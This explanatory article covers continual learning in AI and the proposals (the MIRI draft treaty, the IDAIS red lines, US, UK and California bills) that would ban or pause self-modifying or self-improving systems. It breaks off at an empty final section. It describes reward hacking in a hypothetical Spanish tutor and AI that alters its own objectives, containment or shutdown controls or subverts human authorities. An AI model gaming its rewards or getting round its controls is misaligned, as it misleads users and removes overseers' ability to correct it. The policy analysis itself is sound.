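# Continual learning in AI and proposals to ban self-modifying systems

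## What does it mean for an AI system to keep learning after release?

Continual learning in artificial intelligence is lasting change in what an AI system knows or does as a result of its use after release. Most AI products learn only a little this way, because the models inside them stop changing once they are released. Many researchers and companies want to remove that limit. Several bills and draft treaties would ban or pause AI that modifies or improves itself, and some of their wording could also cover continual learning.

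### Weights, training and the frozen model

The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which are huge collections of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. Developers train the network by running examples through it (for a language model, mostly text with the next word hidden), measuring how wrong each output is, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these adjustments, the weights determine how the model responds to whatever a person types.

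A model is released when its developer opens the finished version to users, and its weights normally stop changing then. A model is frozen if its weights do not change while people use it. For example, telling a frozen chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. That example comes from *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication that covers AI.

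Developers can change a model after its first round of training in several ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data for a particular use, as when a law firm trains a general model on its own contracts. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of worked examples. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When the scores come from people, or from a second model that imitates people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it accounts for much of a chatbot's polite manner. Companies usually do both kinds of training in large batches before release.

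Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For example, to modify a 4,000 by 4,000 grid of 16 million weights, a developer can train two strips, one 4,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,000, and add their product to the grid. The strips hold 64,000 numbers in total. Transformer compares the added weights to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is fine for small changes, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an absurd number of sticky notes.

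The main technical obstacle to continuing to train the whole model as new data comes in is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when new training overwrites the weights that held them. A network spreads what it has learned across its weights instead of storing French and chemistry separately, so heavy training on one subject disturbs the others. Researchers first saw this in toy networks more than 35 years ago. It still affects large language models, and Transformer reports some evidence that it is worse in bigger ones. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but then they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

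Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied a factory version of the problem at the German engineering company Bosch, where models predict when machines need maintenance. Over five years, the factory data grew to cover 25 product configurations. Updating a model for the newest configuration can make it worse at older ones that are still in production, and the machines generate too much sensor data for the company to store it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. Forgetting is therefore manageable in at least one narrow setting, though a general-purpose model has far more to forget.

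### Three levels of learning after release

A system can learn after release without any change to its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three levels according to where the change occurs.

A programmer's AI coding assistant keeps writing error messages straight to the screen, but her team requires every message to go through a shared logging tool. She corrects the assistant.

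At level one, learning within a session, her correction becomes part of the context window, the text the model takes in each time it produces an answer. The assistant uses the logging tool for the rest of the afternoon because every new request includes the instruction. Then she closes the session, and the next morning the assistant returns to its old behavior. Strictly speaking, this hardly counts as continual learning, since nothing lasts. But sessions have become long enough to hold a good deal of learning. Several companies now offer context windows of one to two million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and two million tokens is roughly 25 novels' worth of text.

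At level two, learning through stored memory, the software around the model writes a line to a file, such as "this project sends messages through the logger", and loads that file into the context window whenever she starts work. The correction now lasts, though the weights haven't changed, and she can read or delete the line. Chatbots that carry memories from one conversation to the next work this way. So does retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents in an outside store and adds them to the context window. Transformer compares a model in this position to Leonard, the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

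Level three is learning through changed weights. A training process takes the episode, both the code she rejected and the version she accepted, and adjusts the weights so that the accepted kind becomes more likely. In the next session, the assistant uses the logging tool by default without needing a note, so there is no line she can delete to undo the change. Weight changes can also affect behavior nobody meant to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a case of ordinary one-off training in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model bring up goblins more often.

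Levels two and three can both run separately for each user or centrally for everyone, and the difference matters a lot. If the developer keeps private add-on weights for the programmer's team, her rule stays with her team. If the developer instead updates the model that all customers share, an assistant at another company may start calling a logging tool that the project there does not have.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also put the idea in mathematical form. Let z stand for everything inside the system that can affect its next answer, including the conversation so far, the stored notes and the weights. Given an input x, the system draws its output from a probability distribution, p(· | z, x). After each exchange, an update rule computes a new z from the current z, the input, the output and any feedback. In a fully frozen system z never changes, so the same question gives the same distribution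 of answers for every user on every day. If z can change, two people who started with identical products may have noticeably different ones a month later, which is why the researchers want testers to follow a system's behaviour over time as well as examine it at release.

Their "frozen system" is stricter than the everyday "frozen model". A chatbot with a memory feature runs on a frozen model, since its weights don't change, but the system as a whole learns. A lot of confusion about whether today's AI learns from its users arises because some people mean the weights and others mean the product.

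Some systems don't fit a single level. Google's Titans design, for example, attaches a small memory module to a larger core model. The module updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input, while the core stays frozen, so only a small part of the system is at level three.

Timing also makes the boundary unclear. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning by users and new versions from the developer because, they argue, neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation. That seems right for a model that a company replaces twice a year, but the distinction blurs if the company trains each new version on its users' conversations and releases one every month, then every week, then every night. Eventually, users would no longer notice separate versions. Live learning is the fast end of this range, where use changes the weights within hours or days without a separate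 release. The programmer's correction at level three is live learning if the assistant absorbs it by the end of the week, but ordinary product development using her data if it only reaches her in next year's model.

### Learning from use and building a successor

Recursive self-improvement is a different idea, in which AI designs and builds more capable AI, which then does the same, with little human input. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes an early version of the idea from the computer scientist I. J. Good. He wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

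Two cases show how different this is from continual learning. The first is a spam filter that its operator retrains every night on the messages users marked as junk that day, so by morning it catches a scam that got through the day before. The filter's weights change as it learns from use, but it will never design another spam filter. The second case, the Bosch maintenance models, belongs in the same category.

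In the second case, a company has an AI model design the next model. The model writes the training code, runs experiments, keeps what works and produces a better successor. AI has improved, but the first model's own weights need not have changed, and no user has taught it anything.

The second case is already partly real. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its codebase as of May. Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it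 4 times faster. Lines of code are a crude measure, as Anthropic concedes, and the speed test has a fixed goal, which makes it unusually easy to automate. The rise from 3 to 52 came between one released model and a later one, so it did not depend on any single model learning while in use.

For now, people choose most of the goals. Anthropic wrote that its models still fell short in judging what to work on, and that it had not reached recursive self-improvement, which it defines as a system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that by September 2026 Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The article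 also reports that the leading companies disagree about what recursive self-improvement means. Some apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, others only to a fully autonomous process. The broader practice is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. A law that used the broad definition would cover routine work at any large AI company, so the strict one is more useful.

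The two ideas overlap in an agent that does AI research and gets better at it through experience. Anthropic describes an incident in which tens of thousands of training jobs started failing after an ordinary software upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. Claude tried the settings one by one, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. If the agent kept the lesson, either as a note or in its weights, that would be continual learning of the same kind as the programmer's logging rule. It would also make the next round of model building a little faster. If the agent's research were about better ways for AI to learn from experience, each improvement would help produce the next one.

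It is unclear how much this loop would add. The experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe split roughly into those who expected rapid progress towards highly automated AI research and those who expected progress to level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

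A self-modification ban prohibits AI systems from changing their own weights, code, goals or controls. People who fear a runaway loop of AI building AI have an obvious reason to want one. But a ban on all "systems that change themselves" would also cover products that learn: the spam filter, the Bosch models, the social media feed that adjusts to each user's clicks, and arguably the coding assistant that adds a line to its own notes. Limiting the rule to weights would exclude the notes, but it could still cover the spam filter if a court treated automatic retraining as the system changing itself. The narrower rule would also not cover a frozen model whose job is to design its successor, because that model doesn't change itself.

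## Which proposals would restrict AI that changes itself, and what do they say about learning?

Most proposals target either superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, or AI that builds better AI. Their sponsors rarely mention products that learn from users. But regulators and courts would have to apply the text as written, so the spam filter that retrains every night and the coding assistant that learns a team's logging rule are useful for testing each proposal.

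### The 2024 red lines

The earliest and broadest wording comes from a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a short list of red lines there. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which the signers meant to include making new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement names no companies, sets no size limit or end date, and has no legal force.

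Whether the spam filter crosses this line depends on what counts as approval. In one sense, an engineer approved the nightly retraining by setting it up, but nobody reviewed last night's update before it took effect. If approving the process once is enough, the red line forbids very little that companies sell today. If each change needs its own approval, live learning is nearly impossible, because every update would have to wait for a reviewer. The signers left this open, which is fine in a declaration but would be a serious gap in a statute.

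ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, published a plan called *A Narrow Path* later in 2024. It asked governments to prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and, as a supporting measure, to prohibit AIs that improve other AIs at machine speed. This wording is aimed more at AI research than at learning. The spam filter seems to fall outside the ban because an ordinary training program updates it, not another AI. A harder case is a chatbot whose maker uses a second AI to choose which conversations the chatbot learns from, then retrains it every few hours. In that case, one AI is quickly improving another, though the purpose may only be better customer service.

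### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has written the most complete text, a draft treaty with numbered articles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the reasoning for it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI share human aims, so the United States and China should lead a coalition that halts progress towards one until somebody finds out how, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI in the meantime. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful capabilities, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and end the United States' technical lead. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, and no government has adopted the draft.

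The treaty covers learning through its definition of training. Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods. Parameters include weights, and the listed examples include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The nightly update to the spam filter is therefore a training run, and so is an update that writes the logging rule into the coding assistant's weights. Adding a line to the assistant's notes file is not, because it doesn't change the parameters.

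*Article IV* restricts training runs according to their size, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), rather than banning them all. The rules are stricter for post-training, which means any training after a model's first large round and any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect.

| Size of the training run | First training of a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
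| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free, no oversight | Free, no oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Report beforehand, possible monitoring | Report beforehand, possible monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Report beforehand, possible monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

These limits are low by the standards of the leading companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have exceeded the ceiling. But even the lowest tier is a lot of computing for a specialised product, equal to about a week of non-stop work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A spam filter or a set of factory maintenance models would probably never come near it. A general-purpose chatbot that learned from millions of users might, and it would be subject to the lower of the two ceilings, because nearly all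 learning after release is post-training.

Neither article has a rule for when one training run ends and the next begins. A company could treat each night's update as its own small run, or regulators could treat a year of updates as one long run, and that choice could move the same product from the free tier to the reporting tier or past the ban threshold. This hardly matters for one-off training, where a run has an obvious start and finish, but a system that never stops learning has no such boundaries.

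The reporting tier would also fit live learning badly. Before a run starts, a country would have to file a report with all the training code, an estimate of the total FLOP and supervised access to all the data. With live learning, the data would not exist yet, and much of it would later come from users' conversations. The ISIA, the new international agency that would run the treaty, would have 30 days to respond. The run would be approved if the agency did not respond, but the agency could extend the period as often as it liked, subject to appeal. It could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour. The agency would approve in advance a set of small changes to the training procedure, which the country would report as it made them, but this would not cover changes in what the model learns.

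*Article IV* also lets the treaty's Executive Council approve exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that the agency's head considers safe. An exception could permit supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption that the agency will approve runs in the reporting tier. A self-driving car company could then keep retraining on recent near misses, but only with the Council's approval. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so a two-thirds vote would require both, and either could block any exception.

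Live learning would also make enforcement harder. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors monitoring large groups of AI chips first determine whether the chips are running an existing AI or training a new one. That distinction is fairly clear for a frozen model, but a system with live learning does both on the same hardware, sometimes within the same hour.

The limits on research may matter more for continual learning than the limits on size. *Article VIII* restricts improvements to the methods behind frontier models (the most advanced of their time) if they would raise capabilities or make AI development or use more efficient. *Article II* defines those methods to include post-training and exclude anything that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, "such as prompting". Research on a new technique against catastrophic forgetting would therefore be restricted, while research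 on a better way for an assistant to keep notes seems not to be. *Article VIII* also restricts training methods designed for consumer hardware, which would cover research on a phone assistant that adapts its weights on the phone.

A division of the ISIA would sort restricted research into Controlled, which could continue under monitoring, and Banned, which no member country could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish. Work like the Bosch maintenance study could fall into either category or neither, depending on whether the division considered it relevant to frontier models. The treaty would therefore leave most small learning products on the market but might stop the research that would improve them.

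*Article II* also requires members to presume that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. The presumption would apply to a company whose shopping recommender crossed a threshold through careless accounting as much as to a secret weapons programme.

### Bills in the US Congress

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned the most direct American ban on self-improving AI, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), published in The Next Web on 29 September, described the act from CNBC's report of a summary that Khanna had shared. Khanna had not yet introduced the bill and The Next Web had not seen it, so its exact wording was not available. According to the summary, the act would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own".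 Both bans would last until federal guardrails exist and a new agency approves the activity.

The prohibition on changing controls is the more narrowly targeted of the two, because it protects a short list of things instead of forbidding change in general. A model could learn a user's preferred spelling without touching its off switch. "Core objectives" is the vague item on the list, because a neural network does not store its goals in a separate file. The "Nerdy" model's talk of goblins is clearly not a change of core objectives, but a few months of learning from users who reward flattery might be closer to one. The phrase "on their own" could be read as exempting updates that the company designed and scheduled, or as covering any update that no person reviewed.

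Khanna's plan might also restrict learning through licensing. The agency would license both the training and the deployment of models, with a focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. If every weight update counts as training, a company might need a licence that covers continuous updates even where the ban does not apply. This would probably have little effect on the spam filter's operator unless it was one of those four companies. Khanna would also place independent auditors inside every frontier lab, require extensive liability insurance and make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, logging, kill switches or containment. He consulted non-profits including MIRI.

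Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in both scope and procedure. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, announced their forthcoming bill on 3 September 2026, and they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

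The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Reports on the introduced bill describe a higher threshold, AI that exceeds people. The difference matters because a ban on AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks could plausibly cover models already on sale. The summary also covers any system that people could easily modify to meet its definition. This matters for systems that learn while in use, because they are modified all the time by design. Their makers might have to show what a system could become as well as what it is.

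Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the temporary pause covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, ten times the treaty's ceiling for a new model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall below that threshold, and the spam filter and the Bosch models are far below it. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. If updating a released product counts as development, a coding assistant built on a large enough model could probably stay on sale during the pause but would have to stop learning by changing its weights.

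Accounts of the bill differ on self-modification. Stan reports that the bill's summary describes it as a warning sign. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to modify their own functions. A live-learning chatbot would therefore attract the department's attention on Stan's account, but could be illegal on Roll Call's. The other listed characteristics are the ability to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which suggests that the drafters had something much more dangerous in mind than a chatbot that picks up a user's habits. But live learning can fairly be described as a system modifying its own functions, so a prosecutor would not have to stretch the wording far to cover such a chatbot.

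Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but neither Stan nor Roll Call describes a medical exemption like the treaty's. A medical model under 10^25 operations would fall outside the pause only because of its size.

The bill had no number on the day of its introduction. An Associated Press article in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants limits on the technology, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. Federal bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

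The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is much milder. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, to track how well advanced AI can do AI research, and it bans nothing. Companies that volunteer to have NIST evaluate their models would also share estimates of how much AI they use in their own research, including work that no human reviews. *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan, 2026) announced the bill's introduction on 31 August. Harrigan is a North Carolina Republican, and his co-sponsor, George Whitesides, is a California Democrat.

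The bill doesn't cover learning from users, except where an AI agent learns on the job while doing AI research. It would at least gather evidence about the activity that the other bills want to stop, though the workshop report by Toner and colleagues gives reason to doubt that more data would settle how fast that activity will progress. Participation is voluntary and the sponsors promise no new mandates, so a company could decline to share its figures.

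A fourth federal text, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), would let companies share information about AI security risks and agree to delay AI training or release without breaking antitrust law, provided they first notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed it in June. The risks it covers include AI that autonomously improves AI "in a manner that creates a reasonable risk" of one of three harms: help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee the AI or shut it down.

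That harm test addresses the overbreadth problem. The spam filter that improves itself every night falls outside it because the filter creates no reasonable risk of any of the three harms. The coding assistant also falls outside it in most circumstances, but a live-learning agent with access to a power grid might be covered. Two labs could use the exemption to agree not to ship live learning until they had better tests, provided they could tie the delay to one of the listed harms and had no other substantial purpose, such as protecting their market share. The amendment does not require anyone to delay.

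Judging by its title, another draft from 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Autonomous Development Moratorium Act, would pause development that AI does by itself. Whether it would cover a product that learns depends on how it defines "development" and "autonomous." Narrow definitions would cover only AI that designs new models, while broad ones could include any system that retrains without a person starting the job, as the spam filter does.

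### The United Kingdom and California

The British proposal defines the AI it would ban by what it can do, not by how it learns. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, in 2026. It would ban AI that can seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", as quoted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* from Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Out-Law mentions no end date for the ban.

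Under that definition, the spam filter and the coding assistant are both plainly legal, because neither can displace a government, however much it learns. In his speech, Sobel described superintelligence as capable of improving and replicating itself, but the quoted definition does not depend on self-improvement. However, the bill would also monitor and curtail "precursors" to superintelligence. If regulators came to treat the ability to learn without supervision as a precursor, the bill would reach much further than its main definition suggests. A weakness of capability tests is that somebody has to establish what a system can do, and that assessment can go out of date if the system keeps learning.

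The bill is unlikely to become law because Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which an individual MP brings without the government's support. Out-Law notes that such bills rarely pass.

The newest proposals come from California, where two Democratic state senators introduced bills on 7 December 2026. Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, supported by state attorney general Rob Bonta, targets the use of AI to train new AI. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the measure as a set of "speed limits".

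A second report, The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), makes the powers sound more conditional. Frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they use computing power. The emergency services office could step in if AI appeared to be advancing fast enough to threaten security or the developers' control of their systems. It would first have to make certain findings, which could include that it had tried alternatives with the companies. It could then limit research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, make developers spend part of their computing power on reducing risk, or delay the internal use of new frontier models.

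Because the bill rations computing power, its effect on learning depends on how labs must classify their use of it. Retraining a chatbot on customers' corrections is not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. But if a lab's research agent learns from each experiment it runs and then helps train the next model, the same hours of computing serve both ordinary learning and recursive self-improvement. The lab would have a strong incentive to report them only as learning. The power to delay new frontier models raises a similar problem, because someone would have to decide when an internal model that changes every night counts as a new one.

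A simpler and blunter bill from Jerry McNerney would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, and a companion measure would have outside evaluators oversee AI development continuously. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the wider package also includes safety standards and plans for emergency shutdown. The reports don't include the length of the pause or a definition of what it covers, and the bills are still early in the legislative process. Learning from users would remain legal if McNerney defines recursive self-improvement strictly, but the pause could cover some learning after release if he adopts the looser usage of some AI companies.

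### The texts by target

Several proposals contain more than one rule and so appear more than once.

| What the rule targets | Texts | Ordinary learning after release |
|---|---|---|
| The act of learning or self-change | IDAIS-Beijing red line on self-improvement; Sanders–Casar provision on systems that modify their own functions; MIRI treaty's limits on research into training methods | Possibly covered under the red line and Sanders–Casar. The treaty restricts research on better methods, with no size threshold |
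| AI research done by AI | IDAIS-Beijing, for new systems of similar or greater ability; *A Narrow Path*; Khanna; McNerney; Becker, by rationing computing power; Autonomous Development Moratorium Act, by its title; Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which only monitors; Latta amendment, which only permits agreed delays | Mostly outside, if "self-improvement" has a strict definition |
| Protected controls | Khanna, for a model's core objectives, containment and shutdown controls | Outside, unless learning shifts the model's core objectives |
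| Training size | MIRI treaty, from 10^22 FLOP; Sanders–Casar pause, from 10^25 operations | Small products are outside. Large models may be covered, depending on how regulators add up updates |
| Resulting capability | Sanders–Casar permanent ban; Sobel; *A Narrow Path* | Outside, unless learning takes a system over the line |

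## Who argues that learning from experience is the next step for AI, and why?

Most of these texts would restrict learning only by accident. Yet several well-known researchers think AI will make its next large gains by learning from experience, and investors have put billions of dollars behind some of them. A ban on learning after release would hold AI back a great deal if these researchers are right, but much less if a frozen model with good notes can do nearly everything a learning one could.

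### The era of experience

The best-known argument for learning from experience is Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), which argued that AI was running out of useful human data and would have to learn from its own actions. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning.

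Language models got most of their ability by imitating what people have written. Silver and Sutton wrote that in mathematics, coding and science, developers had already used most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon would. More text would help only to a point, because a model can't learn a proof by imitation if nobody has found it yet. Developers can have a model write its own training examples, but a fixed method for doing that stops being useful once the model becomes too strong to learn from the results. An agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) doesn't have this problem if it learns from the results of its actions, because its experience gets richer as it improves.

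Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by attempting problems and using a separate program to check each attempt. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

To extend this from mathematics to ordinary life, an agent would need a long stream of experience rather than short, separate conversations. A health assistant, for example, would use months of data from a user's wearable devices to track how her sleep and exercise responded to its advice, and would accept worse results for a week if that led to better results over the year.

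It would also need scores that measure results. An expert who rates an assistant's cake recipe by reading it is guessing how the cake will turn out, while someone who bakes and eats the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of score a grounded reward. They think expert ratings limit what AI can achieve, because an agent can't discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate.

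Someone still has to decide which results count, and their proposal does this at two levels. A separate neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a single number, the reward, which the agent learns to increase. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine her resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. The user occasionally reports how satisfied she is, and this feedback adjusts how the network calculates the reward. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning that no person supervises.

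The weak point of learning from experience is measuring success. AlphaProof had a checker that accepts only valid proofs, but an AI Spanish tutor that learns from exam results might drill students on old exam questions because that raises scores more than teaching Spanish does. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Silver and Sutton expect user complaints to correct bad rewards over time, but concede that this isn't guaranteed.

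They also want agents to find their own ways of reasoning. An AI trained on the best human thought of a thousand years ago might have explained physics in theological terms, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People got past each stage by running experiments, but a model that only imitates people would be stuck at the stage its data came from. One remedy is a world model, a component that predicts the results of the agent's actions (say, how recommending a gym will change a user's heart rate) and corrects itself when a prediction fails.

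Reinforcement learning had already produced programs that mastered Go, chess, poker and StarCraft, which all have clear rules and a clear winner, but it had not carried over to messier problems. Chatbots could handle messy problems but, unlike those programs, mostly did not discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton thought the two approaches could now be combined, because language models had begun to operate computers and to improve at open-ended reasoning through trial and error.

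The paper makes a stronger case for learning from experience than for learning after release. AlphaProof practised during training, and a developer could freeze the result and ship it. For products that keep learning after release, the paper gives examples of what an assistant might do, but no results. Sutton and a colleague, Khurram Javed, have since argued for learning after release more directly on a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, in an episode called *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learned in advance will be an approximation that it has to keep updating. Sutton also called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a training method that he and his colleagues developed, a much more confident view than most researchers hold.

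Silver and Sutton also say, in a footnote, that an agent can adapt by any means, including by learning from its context. A health assistant with frozen weights and excellent notes could therefore carry out a good part of their plan, and would be legal under a rule that forbids only weight changes.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, came to a similar view from his experience as an employer. In June he described spending over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his show, to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. Although these short language tasks should suit a language model, he rated the results five out of ten. A new human editor might start no better, but his editors improved by noticing what he and the audience liked and adjusting, while the models started every session from the same place.

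Patel compared teaching a frozen model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel thought no set of notes would be good enough, and notes are all that a user can give a frozen model.

Patel conceded that models do learn within a session. When he co-writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but its suggestions improve after he rewrites them. The model loses what it learned when the session ends. Some coding assistants summarise a long session and carry the summary forward, but his own sometimes undid an earlier improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

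From this, Patel forecast that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. Researchers at Anthropic had told him that even then, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting enough data on each task. He put even odds on AI learning a white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people learn at work in roughly the way reinforcement learning does, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He saw the difference as one of degree, with AI judging its own work less reliably and learning less from each example. He thought ordinary fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that software agents failed at longer tasks mostly because they got confused, which more time on the job wouldn't fix.

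Greenblatt added a calculation that shows how much the second weakness matters. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computing in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10^27 FLOP soon, more than 3,000 times as much. If AI learned as much as people do from the same amount of computing, existing hardware would be enough to make it vastly superhuman. By his estimate, one human lifetime of learning would also fall in the range where MIRI's draft treaty bans any further training of an existing model.

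The other reply came from a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might develop, who estimated a 50% chance of flexible learning by the end of 2028. He expected it to arrive gradually. Developers would fine-tune models weekly and later daily, drawing a growing share of the data from real work, until AI researchers (by then largely AI themselves) found a more elegant method.

Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noting that AI labs were paying suppliers to build practice environments where models learn to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this effort is wasted if models will soon learn at work, so labs that think it is worth paying for must not expect that to happen soon.

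Patel thought most jobs depend on skills particular to one workplace, though he accepted that it makes sense to teach a common skill, such as using a browser, once instead of letting every copy learn it again. He gave the example of a biologist who spends part of her day deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at a dinner said that training a model to do this would be easy. But each lab prepares its slides differently, and a person's job contains hundreds of such small judgements that change from day to day, so building a training pipeline for each one would not be worthwhile.

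In Patel's account, copies of a model could merge what they have learned, which people can't do. If one copy learned accounting at one firm and another learned to quote plumbing jobs at a second, the shared model would know both jobs. In June he thought that a model able to learn this way might quite quickly become a superintelligence in effect, without any better algorithms. Because no AI would have designed another AI, a ban on recursive self-improvement in the strict sense would not cover this route, but a ban based on what a system can do, like the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill, eventually would.

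By December he expected slower progress. It would come in stages, rivals would copy each stage within months, and the gains from wider use would shrink. He suggested that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

### What lab leaders have forecast

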